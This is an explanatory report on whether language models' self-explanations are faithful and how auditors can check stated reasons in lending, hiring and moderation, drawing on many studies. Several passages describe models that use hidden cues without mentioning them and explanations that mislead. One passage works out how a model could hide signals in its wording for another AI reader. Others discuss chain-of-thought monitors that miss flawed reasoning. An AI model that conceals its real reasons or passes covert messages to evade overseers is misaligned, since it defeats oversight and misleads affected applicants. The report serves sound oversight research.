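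Dhoot and Hao note that models may have ignored the complex cues because they couldn't decode them or were less inclined to follow them. They therefore measured separately how much each model needed its chain of thought to decode a cue. Even models that could decode cues silently usually didn't, and unmentioned use stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task. Models appear to reveal their use of cues out of habit rather than need, so training could remove this openness.

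METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a chain of thought should be understood as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, not as a story about the model's reasoning. This view fits the evidence well, and such a scratchpad may be enough for monitors that watch for dangerous plans. The view is less encouraging for the oversight of loan and job applications, because a model can approve or reject a one-page application without writing anything down first. Reacting to a name or a religion takes no complex reasoning, so the model probably doesn't need to write down the real reason for these decisions.

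### Comparison with people

People omit and invent reasons too. The best-known evidence comes from a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with common theories about what causes such behavior, not by observing their own minds. Claude seems to do the same when it says it added numbers by carrying the one.

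Later work has found people's reports to be more accurate. Adam Morris and colleagues asked people to choose between options with several attributes and then report how much each attribute had counted. The reports matched the choices fairly well. As described earlier, Plunkett and colleagues found a moderate match when they gave GPT-4o a similar task. Both people and models seem to report more accurately on attributes they were openly weighing than on influences like an item's position in a row, which nobody would think of as a reason.

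Barez and colleagues give three reasons to expect more of a model than of a loan officer, even if loan officers confabulate as well. Institutions can check a professional's account against documents and other evidence, but people often accept a chain of thought without such checks. Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its real aims out of its text. And researchers may inspect a model's internal computation, which they can't do to a person without raising serious legal and moral problems.

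## Which form tells more when a language model explains itself?

An explanation that leaves out one influence can still reveal a lot about how a model decides. Hint experiments can't measure how much, because each checks for a single planted cue. Tests that only look for mentions also favor long explanations. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) points out that a model could pass such a test by repeating its whole input, which would mention every factor without showing which ones mattered. To compare a two-line list with a paragraph, researchers need a measure that applies equally to both.

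### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability is how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions of the model's other answers. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports refusing every request containing the word "bomb" and no others. That would be a bad policy, but if the report is accurate, a reader can predict when the model will refuse a harmless request or accept a dangerous one.

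A typical test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, usually another language model, sees the question and the answer and guesses how the first model will answer a related question.
3. The predictor guesses again with the explanation in view.
4. The researchers put the related question to the first model and score both guesses.

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

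Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives "debts too high" as the reason. The related question might be the same application with half the debt. A predictor that relies on the stated reason will predict an approval. If the model rejects the application again, the explanation has misled the predictor, and enough such cases make the gain negative.

The measure works for a reason code, a highlighted sentence or an essay. But it doesn't establish what caused the original answer, and an explanation can also raise the predictor's accuracy by giving it information about the task.

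### Fixed sentences and fluent ones

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) provides the closest direct comparison of fixed and free wording. Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini was the predictor.

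A program computed some of the explanations by altering parts of the passage, measuring the effect on the model's answer and picking out the most influential sentence or word. The researchers either inserted these into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o mini turn them into one fluent sentence. The models self-reported the other explanations, either by justifying an answer after giving it or by reasoning step by step beforehand.

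The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that the predictor got exactly right:

| Explanation | Source | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the top sentence | Computed | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with the top sentence and word | Computed | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Template with the top word | Computed | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
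| Fluent rewrite of the same evidence | Computed | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation after the answer | Self-reported | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | Self-reported | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Chains of thought did best by far, while explanations written after the answer did little better than the rewrites. Both are free prose from the same model and similar in length, averaging 31 and 26 words for Llama, so neither form nor length accounts for most of the difference.

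The templates and the rewrites draw on the same evidence but word it differently. The templates scored 6 to 15 points higher, depending on the model and the template. One likely reason is that the rewrites dropped details. When a question asked who had patented an engine in 1805, the template quoted the whole relevant sentence, which also included the engineer Arthur Woolf's 1804 invention of a way to reduce heating and cooling. The rewrite kept only the patent, so a predictor facing a second question about the 1804 invention could have found the answer in the template but not in the rewrite.

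This matters more because the predictor's instructions contained the two questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage the model was answering from. A quoted sentence therefore gave the predictor part of the missing text. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence from the passage raised accuracy by 4.5 points, so about a quarter of the template's 16.9-point gain came from seeing any sentence at all. The advantage also depended on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's template sentences fell to 3.9 points, while chains of thought still added 17.9.

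Like reason codes, the templates had fixed wording, but they had no fixed list of reasons, since any sentence in any passage could fill the slot. The single words were as short as codes, but a word like "Arthur" conveys much less than "length of credit history". The experiment is therefore a fairly good test of whether fluency helps (it didn't) but a poor test of fixed lists of reasons.

### Information about the model or about the task

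One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed 1890. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and with it the predictor changed its guess to "no answer", the model's actual answer. The explanation helped, but anyone who could read the passage would have known that fact without it.

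Hong and Roth checked how much of the gain was of this kind by giving the predictor one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another model's answers:

| Model whose answers the predictor guessed | Gain from its own chain of thought | Gain from the other models' |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) |

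Between 79% and 98% of the gain remained when the reasoning came from a different model, which left 0.4 to 5 points specific to the model. The models may reason alike, so part of the overlap could be information about how they all work. But Mistral's reasoning isn't an account of how Llama works, and the simplest interpretation is that much of the gain comes from information about the passage and the questions.

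In another test, Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate each model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training material, and then tested it on new questions with the passage included. Training on template sentences changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, while training on chains of thought added 15.3 points when it imitated Llama and 3.3 when it imitated Mistral. Learning from explanations differs from reading them, but the result fits the suspicion that the templates had mostly been supplying missing text.

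A predictor can also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested how well predictors could guess a classifier's labels for texts, such as whether it would label a short biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong half the time, which meant that a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the label names scored above 70%, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations, of three kinds, improved the predictions little.

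The quality of the explanations hardly seemed to matter either. One method explained the label "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both led to the same average score on the dentist, physician and surgeon texts. When the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless names to stop the predictor from guessing, the best-scoring explanation simply revealed which label each name stood for.

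A low gain may therefore mean the predictor didn't need the explanation, and a high gain may mean the explanation was leaky. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more often on cases where the model is wrong and including a deliberately leaky explanation for comparison.

### The positive case

The strongest evidence that self-explanations are informative comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026). They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Most cases briefly described a person, and the models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. The two cases in each pair were real records that differed in at most two features.

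The predictors saw both descriptions in full, so an explanation couldn't help just by revealing facts about the case. Because the predictors were often right without any help, the researchers divided the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it adds 10 of a possible 30 points, so its normalized gain is 33%. Averaged over five predictors, the 18 models' explanations had normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The best models' explanations eliminated about a third of the predictors' errors.

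Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%.

The gain also varied by subject, with a normalized average of 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Misleading explanations of this kind, which led all five predictors to the wrong answer, made up 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. An auditor studying a whole system may accept that rate in exchange for better predictions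 on average, but the better average doesn't help an applicant who receives a misleading letter.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. Normalized gains fell in every family, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5). They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the drop was small. Outsiders' explanations still delivered 88% to 95% of the gain, so another capable model could supply most of the useful information by inferring why anyone would give that answer.

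A different test found no such advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. Each model learned from examples about itself and, separately, from the same kind of examples about the other. The models predicted themselves no better than they predicted each other. Both were much smaller than most of the models in the positive case, and the training may have given an outside model everything a model could know about itself. It remains unsettled whether larger models have useful private knowledge of their decisions.

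### A fixed list with known weights

When a language model lists the features that mattered most to its decision, the list may describe what ought to matter rather than what did. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) compared each model's own ranking of features with one based on how the features affected its answers and one based on statistical relationships in the data. The models' own rankings matched the data better than their behavior did. The models could identify the informative features but didn't rely on them accordingly. An auditor who checked such a list against common sense would find it reassuring, even though it doesn't accurately show which features the model relied on.

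The experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this problem because the models learned random preferences. The researchers also tested whether practice in reporting those preferences improved reports about characters that the models had never seen, for whom they relied on preferences they already had. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
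|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, before practice in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people is about 0.80.

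These reports are lists, and they left out no relevant attribute because the random weights applied to exactly the five attributes that the models had to score. A lender that asks a language model to score a list of factors can't be sure its list is complete, because the model may be relying on a factor that isn't on it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what accurate reports of this kind show. They set two conditions for strong introspection. A report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and it must come from a process that represents those states as its subject. They illustrate the second condition with an imagined rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the model exceeds a threshold. The rule's reports would be accurate even though it would not monitor anything.

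They re-examined two other kinds of experiment. In one, models had appeared to read their own internal states, but simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better. They did not repeat the work by Plunkett and colleagues, which they credit with strong controls against guessing from the input. But they note that a model could have stored a description of its preferences during training and be reciting it rather than observing its decisions as they happen. Plunkett and colleagues also leave this possibility open.

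An accurate stored description may be good enough for an overseer, but it describes a general policy, and an applicant needs the reasons for one decision. An auditor could get those reasons by multiplying the reported weights by the applicant's values, but only if the model decides by adding up weighted factors. A stored description could also become outdated if further training changed how the model decides.

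Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, investigated whether the reports have the same origin as the decisions. They call a report grounded if the process it describes actually causes it. Using a similar setup, they trained Qwen3-32B on choices alone and tested it at two points:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the weights it used and the intended ones | 0.82 | 0.92 |
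| Correlation between the weights it reported and the ones it used | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model had mostly learned how to choose long before it could report how it was choosing. Smaller models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made good choices but never learned to report how they made them. Their reports ended up negatively correlated with the weights they used.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well and filled in the five numbers in the correct format at least 90% of the time, but only one reported accurately, and the format couldn't show which one did. The researchers measured which of each model's trained components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the two sets had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues can therefore separate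 the groups on average without reading the reports. The method requires access to the model's internals, and so far it has worked only on models built to differ in this way.

### Explanations that look more human

A model can also explain a decision by describing what would have changed it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten open models classified movie reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to try to change its own classification. A model might replace "dull" with "gripping" to turn a negative review into a positive one. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model and counted the edit as faithful if the classification changed.

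In one version of the experiment, the model first had to identify the reasons for its classification and then edit those parts of the text. These edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they changed the classification less often. Someone comparing the edits by eye would probably have preferred the less faithful ones. Kalyvas and colleagues suspect that the stated reasons reflected the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision. In their summary, they say only that this step didn't consistently improve faithfulness, so the effect probably varied between models and tasks.

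A model may correctly identify what mattered and still edit clumsily, so a failed edit isn't always a false explanation. Ability clearly played a part, since each doubling of model size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the share of successful edits. The models had between 1 billion and a little over 70 billion parameters, so frontier models would probably do better.

Writing out reasons can also change the decision itself. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of getting predictions about customers from a language model. One reads a score directly, and the other has the model write a few sentences first. On voucher data, the sentences gave little weight to the strongest predictor, how often a customer had used vouchers before, and emphasized measures of activity that predicted almost nothing. The study describes such text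 as a "normatively plausible account" of the decision. On coupon data, after the model had written its reasons, 87% of the predicted probabilities were below 2% or above 98%, whereas the direct scores were spread smoothly.

A lender that required its model to write an explanation before each decision might therefore get different decisions, though not necessarily better ones. The explanation could be a fairly accurate account of a worse decision. However, the two methods gave similar results where the text stayed focused on the strongest predictor.

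### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published study in which one model justifies the same decisions both from a fixed list and in free prose, and the factors that drove those decisions are known. Hong and Roth used fixed wording without a fixed list, the experiments with random weights used only a list, and the positive case used only free prose.

Karvonen and colleagues came closest to answering this question. They collected examples of odd behavior by language models and edited the prompts to look for the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

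The researchers used cases like this to train models in two forms of self-explanation. In the closed form, a model answered yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change its behavior. In the open form, it explained the behavior in its own words. Training on the closed form produced consistent improvements, including on types of prompts that the models hadn't trained on. The trained models predicted their own behavior about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 predicted it from the same transcripts. After training on the open form, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they described specific edits with confidence and were often wrong about the effects.

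This favors closed answers, but the comparison is uneven. A yes-or-no question supplies the suspected cause, so the model only has to judge it, but it has to find the cause itself when it gives an open explanation. The researchers also checked the yes-or-no answers against measured outcomes, while they scored the explanations by whether they helped a predictor. They consider the open form more useful in practice because it can reveal a cause that nobody thought to ask about.

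*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives weaker evidence in the same direction. It compares models that explained a classification by listing the important words, blanking them out or editing them. Training with one-word explanations improved faithfulness consistently across explanation lengths only for models that listed the words. But the lists could contain any word in the text, so they weren't drawn from a fixed vocabulary either.

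Closed answers also have weaknesses. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models that handle both images and text predicted how they would answer if given a second input, such as a picture to go with a description, choosing from the same set of answers as in the task itself. The models mostly underestimated how often the extra input would change their answer. Their predictions also depended heavily on the instructions. On one dataset, removing a sentence that described repeating the current answer as normal raised the median predicted rate of change from 10.3% to 32.0%.

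A proper test is difficult partly because researchers can't observe a model's true reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that even when a study constructs a known answer, that answer is relative to a particular task and way of intervening on the model. Random weights avoid much of this problem for simple choices, and the setup used by Plunkett and colleagues would need only modest changes. After each choice, the model could pick its two main reasons from a list in one session and write a short paragraph explaining the choice in another. A predictor with a full description of the options could then use each version to guess the model's next choices. Repeating the test with explanations written by a different model would show how much of the gain in accuracy came from general knowledge.

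In some trials, the researchers could also remove the attribute with the largest weight from the list and add an "other" option. A model choosing from the list could then indicate at most that something was missing, while a model writing a paragraph could name the missing attribute. The results would show how often models name it and how often they give a more conventional reason instead.

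## Which form is easier for an auditor to check?

A lender may send tens of thousands of denial notices a year, and an auditor with limited time has to find out whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The auditor can count the reasons, change a fact that a reason names and run the decision again, or investigate a random sample of cases. A fixed list makes counting and rerunning much easier, but it helps less with the hardest part, finding out what caused a decision.

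### Counting the reasons

An auditor can tabulate reason codes by applicant group, branch or month in a few minutes. If "length of employment" accounts for 10% of denials among men and 25% among women, or if its share jumps after the lender updates its model, the auditor knows which denials to examine.

The EU's content moderation database shows what this can achieve on a large scale. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes its statements of reasons as the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed content. Each statement must cover the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, and any use of automation. Trujillo and colleagues compared their 630 million statements with the totals that the same platforms published in their own transparency reports. Earlier researchers had to make such comparisons by hand, but a program can read the harmonized formats. The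 two columns below should roughly match:

| Actions in the second half of 2025 | Database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, enforcing its terms on its own initiative | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| LinkedIn, same | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat, same | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads), same | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat, after a notice of illegal content | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |

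The coded fields on automation also conflicted with other evidence. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, although it made them almost instantly.

It would be very hard to find these contradictions in 630 million paragraphs of prose. But a mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), which proposed this kind of cross-check, points out that platforms supply both sets of figures, so the check tests their consistency rather than their accuracy. A platform that made the same error in both sets would pass the check.

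### Changing the named fact

An auditor can link each reason code to the relevant application fields once, then reuse that link for every notice. A program can then lower the debt in every application denied for "debts too high", rerun the decisions and count how many change. With free-form letters, someone first has to work out which fields each sentence refers to.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, started with 14 resumes that met every requirement of a job. They then removed evidence of required qualifications or added evidence of preferred ones, which gave 210 versions in all. Four open models assessed them. In one task, the models had to label individual qualifications "present", "absent" or "unclear". The researchers knew the right labels because they had made the edits themselves.

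All four models reliably detected added qualifications. When three required qualifications were missing, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The fixed labels made these failures easy to count.

An auditor who looks only at the final decision can miss an effect. For one software job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. If the system provides scores, an auditor should therefore compare them as well as the outcomes.

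A rerun can also mislead. As with the either-or penalties described earlier, lowering the debt may not reverse a denial even if debt was a real reason for it. If the denial does reverse, debt mattered, but an unmentioned factor may have mattered more. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, which is why Roy and colleagues ran each assessment 20 times.

### How many cases to sample

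Suppose a share *r* of a lender's notices misreport the reason, and an auditor draws *n* notices at random and investigates each one fully. Then

chance of finding no misreports = (1 − *r*)^*n*

With *r* at 2% and *n* at 149, this is 4.9%. An auditor who finds no misreports in 149 cases can therefore rule out a rate of 2% or more at 95% confidence. Lower rates need larger samples:

| Misreport rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
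|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample sizes are the same for codes and prose, and they hardly depend on how many notices the lender sends. If the auditor finds one misreport in the sample, the number of cases needed for the 2% rate rises from 149 to 236.

A sample with no misreports is less reassuring if misreports are concentrated in a small group. Suppose 5% of applicants have unusual finances and a fifth of their notices are false, while all other notices are accurate. The overall rate is then 1%, and a sample of 149 would contain no misreports 22% of the time. To rule out a 2% rate in each of ten groups, the auditor needs 149 accurate notices and no false ones from each group, or 1,490 in total.

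A program can recalculate every notice when the reasons are computed, so the auditor may not need a sample. But when the model reports its own reasons, the auditor has to investigate each of the 149 cases separately, whether the model chose a code or wrote a paragraph.

### How much a list can hide or tell

The sample credit form has 23 listed reasons. If a notice gives one to four of them, the number of possible notices is

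23 + 253 + 1,771 + 8,855 = 10,902

A notice can carry at most about 13.4 bits of information, which is the base-2 logarithm of 10,902. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

A fixed list limits how much hidden information a justification can carry. A model that writes freely could use its choice of words to send a signal that people would overlook, for example to another AI system that reads the same file. A letter with two equally natural wordings at each of 14 points has 16,384 possible versions, which is more than the list allows if the order of the codes is ignored. The order can also carry a signal. If the model controls it, the number of possible notices rises to 223,675, or 17.8 bits, so a lender concerned about this should sort the codes by a fixed rule.

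The limit doesn't prevent small leaks, since one bit is enough to mark whether an applicant belongs to a particular ethnic group. The limit also disappears if the form has an "other" line that the model can fill in.

The same limit applies to the information a justification can contain. A lender that denied a million applications would send each possible notice to an average of 92 applicants. No notice could show how far an applicant's income fell short, or that two problems counted only because they occurred together.

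### Turning prose into codes

To count reasons given in prose, an auditor has to sort them into categories. The auditor ends up with a list anyway, and the sorting adds errors.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI models judged whether images offered as legal evidence were real. The models wrote 5,599 explanations, and the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 give each one up to three codes. They began with ten codes and added three after a pilot with 200 reasons. One new code was for template answers, in which a model stated that the image had no signs of AI generation but gave no concrete observation.

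Free-form explanations have an advantage when an auditor finds that a category is missing, because the auditor can add it and sort the saved text again. The auditor can't do this if the lender ticked "other" and wrote nothing.

The model that does the sorting, often called the extractor, shouldn't see information that could influence its choices. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) describes an extractor that coded respondents' comments on product ideas without seeing their ratings or final choices. It could not record a feature as a reason just because the product had it. Credit audits need a similar rule. An extractor that sees an applicant's file might record "debts too high" because the debts were high, even though the letter never mentioned them. The researchers also selected the comments the extractor was most likely to have miscoded for checking,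 such as those where it found no reasons.

Extracting reasons from free-form explanations can work well when the reasons are concrete facts. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 language models explain denials by rule systems, including eligibility rules for US benefits, and used Qwen3-14B to list the facts each explanation gave as reasons. Arunkumar measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A second extractor agreed with the first at 0.90 on explanations from six of the models and at 0.83 on explanations from the other 14. Agreement with hand labels on 200 explanations was also 0.83.

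Those are good results, but they leave room for errors that matter in an audit. In 2% to 8% of explanations in one part of the study, the extractor missed a fact that the text stated word for word. The errors also made explanations more likely to pass. When Arunkumar used the labels to judge whether explanations gave applicants a way to reverse the denial, eight of the 200 passed only with the extractor's labels and one only with the human's.

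Extraction is much harder when categories overlap. Ranucci and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels for 75 passages from platform policies with one researcher's labels. Only 30% of the model's labels matched the researcher's, and the model found 43% of the labels the researcher had assigned. The researcher had no formal legal training, so some of the disagreement may be human error.

### When most flags are wrong

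An auditor might use a language model to read every explanation and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose 2% of explanations misreport the reason, the checker catches 90% of these, and it wrongly flags 5% of the accurate ones. For 10,000 explanations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Accurate | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

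Only 180 of the 670 flags, about 27%, are correct. There are 49 accurate explanations for every misreport, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags. Lowering that rate to 1% would raise the share of correct flags to 65%. These rates are invented, but extraction errors like those in Arunkumar's study could easily cause a false-alarm rate of a few percent. Codes avoid extraction errors, although a checker can still be wrong about whether a code is true.

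The auditor could try to estimate the misreport rate from the total number of flags, without trusting any individual flag. If *f* is the share of explanations flagged, then

*f* = 0.90*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*), so *r* = (*f* − 0.05) / 0.85

With 6.7% flagged, the estimated misreport rate is 2%, which is correct, but the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. From the same flags, an auditor who assumed a false-alarm rate of 4% would estimate 3.1%, and one who assumed 6% would estimate 0.8%. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point requires hand-checking about 1,800 accurate explanations. For an auditor who only wants to know whether the misreport rate is below 2%, investigating 149 random cases by hand is much less work.

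### Supplying the missing fact

A specific sentence can make a claim an auditor can test. Rastogi relied on such claims in the quiz experiment described earlier, in which models named a fact that a rejected option's profile lacked. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had to decide which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out "The Hole in the Wall" because its profile didn't mention the director's death.

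Rastogi then asked the question again in five versions:

- the original question, to check that the model repeated its choice
- the missing fact added to the rejected option's profile
- an irrelevant sentence of similar length added to that same profile
- the missing fact added to the profile of an option the model hadn't mentioned
- the irrelevant sentence added to the unmentioned option's profile

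In the example, adding a sentence about a director's death to the rejected film made the model choose that film. None of the other versions changed the model's answer.

The results were mixed. The table shows the number of questions where one edit led the model to choose the edited option and the other edit didn't. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after Rastogi corrected for twelve comparisons.

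| Comparison | Four options (about 380 questions) | Six options (about 550 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | 25 to 7* | 32 to 15 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | 17 to 6 | 22 to 5* |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or the unmentioned option | 19 to 9 | 36 to 9* |

Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect of the missing fact at an unmentioned option. That effect wasn't significant with four options. It was significant with six, but the result depended on one of the three models. Even the clearest evidence for the stated reasons, the 25 to 7 in the first row, comes from a small share of cases. In 93% of those questions, the model responded to the missing fact no differently than it would have to an irrelevant sentence.

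The strongest result, the 36 to 9 in the last row, did not depend on what the added sentence said. Irrelevant text changed the model's choice more often when it was added to the option the model had considered and rejected than when it was added elsewhere. An auditor who edits a loan file and sees the decision change could therefore mistake the effect of editing for the effect of the changed fact. Reruns with irrelevant edits would help to separate the two.

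A simpler check is to read the profiles, which requires no rerun. An auditor could have found the false complaints mentioned earlier this way, which made up about 32% of the specific complaints. The same check works on a precise code such as "no credit file", but not on a vague one.

Software can easily misread prose, as Rastogi's own did. In 17.1% of the responses Rastogi could check, the program that extracted the models' choices returned the option a model had just rejected. In one response, the model chose option E and then explained why it ruled out A, and the program recorded A. Uncorrected, this error would have led Rastogi to report six significant differences across the study instead of four. Another rule, meant to find statements about parents and children, matched the letters "son" inside "person" and "Johnson". If the models had given each choice in a separate field with a fixed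 set of letters, the program wouldn't have had to find it in a sentence.

### Faithful reasons and reliable checkers

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers have to test faithfulness and monitorability separately, because a monitor may fail even when the reasoning it reads is faithful, and may succeed without getting any information from that reasoning. They define monitorability as a particular monitor's ability to detect the behavior of interest more accurately than a simple baseline.

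In one study, three open models looked for security flaws in computer code. A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1) judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had found incorrect, the jury labeled only four incorrect, 27 partially correct and three correct.

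According to one analysis that the jury accepted, null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, could make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. This is impossible because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same null character. The explanation was coherent, but the jurors had all the information they needed to reject it.

For the main model, the jury chose the right label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. A human expert with the same information agreed with the original reviewer much more closely than the jury did. When the researchers required the jurors to quote evidence from the code, the jury went from accepting too much to accepting almost nothing.

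The researchers deliberately included many cases the monitor had got wrong, so 4 out of 34 isn't a typical detection rate. Newer models would probably do better, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The jury's failure also doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw, the main model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that the stated step influenced the answer.

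In a version of the hint experiment, a monitor had to identify whether a professor's supposed endorsement had changed the model's answer, and it was right in all 22 cases. But the model gave the hinted answer in every changed case and the correct answer in every other case, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. The monitor's score therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning was accurate or even useful.

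Li and colleagues want researchers to state which property they claim and which links in the argument they have tested. For credit notices, an auditor would have to show that the reasons reflect the decision, and separately that the checker can detect reasons that don't. A lender has shown neither if it reports only that a language model reviewed its letters and found few problems.

### Codes chosen by habit or for their innocence

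Reason codes are easy to count, but they are also easy to fill in without thinking. An auditor can't tell from tables of codes alone whether a lender chose them carefully or assigned them by habit in the usual proportions. If the auditor took all of a lender's denials from one month and shuffled the codes among applicants in the same group, most of the notices would become false, but every table of codes by group and month would stay the same.

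Police stops offer some evidence of how this happens. US officers need specific grounds for suspicion before stopping someone on the street. In *Following the Script*, Fagan and Geller (2015) found that officers' stated grounds had become shared scripts that varied with the suspect's race and the neighborhood. They concluded that these scripts defeat the legal requirement for individual reasons.

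Stock reasons can survive court review. Mejia (2026), in *Unfettered Suspicion and Racialized Policing*, reviewed New York appeals decisions from the decade after *Floyd v. City of New York*, a major case on police stops. In over 75% of them, the courts relied on vague factors such as "furtive movement" or presence in a high-crime area.

People can also choose a reason because nobody is likely to object to it. *Whack-A-Mole Reasonable Suspicion* describes how officers began to cite "blading" after terms such as "furtive movements" drew criticism. The word can mean turning to look at an officer while walking away, standing in a way that suggests a hidden weapon, or appearing ready to attack. An auditor who only counted codes would have seen the criticized reason decline and might have thought practice had improved.

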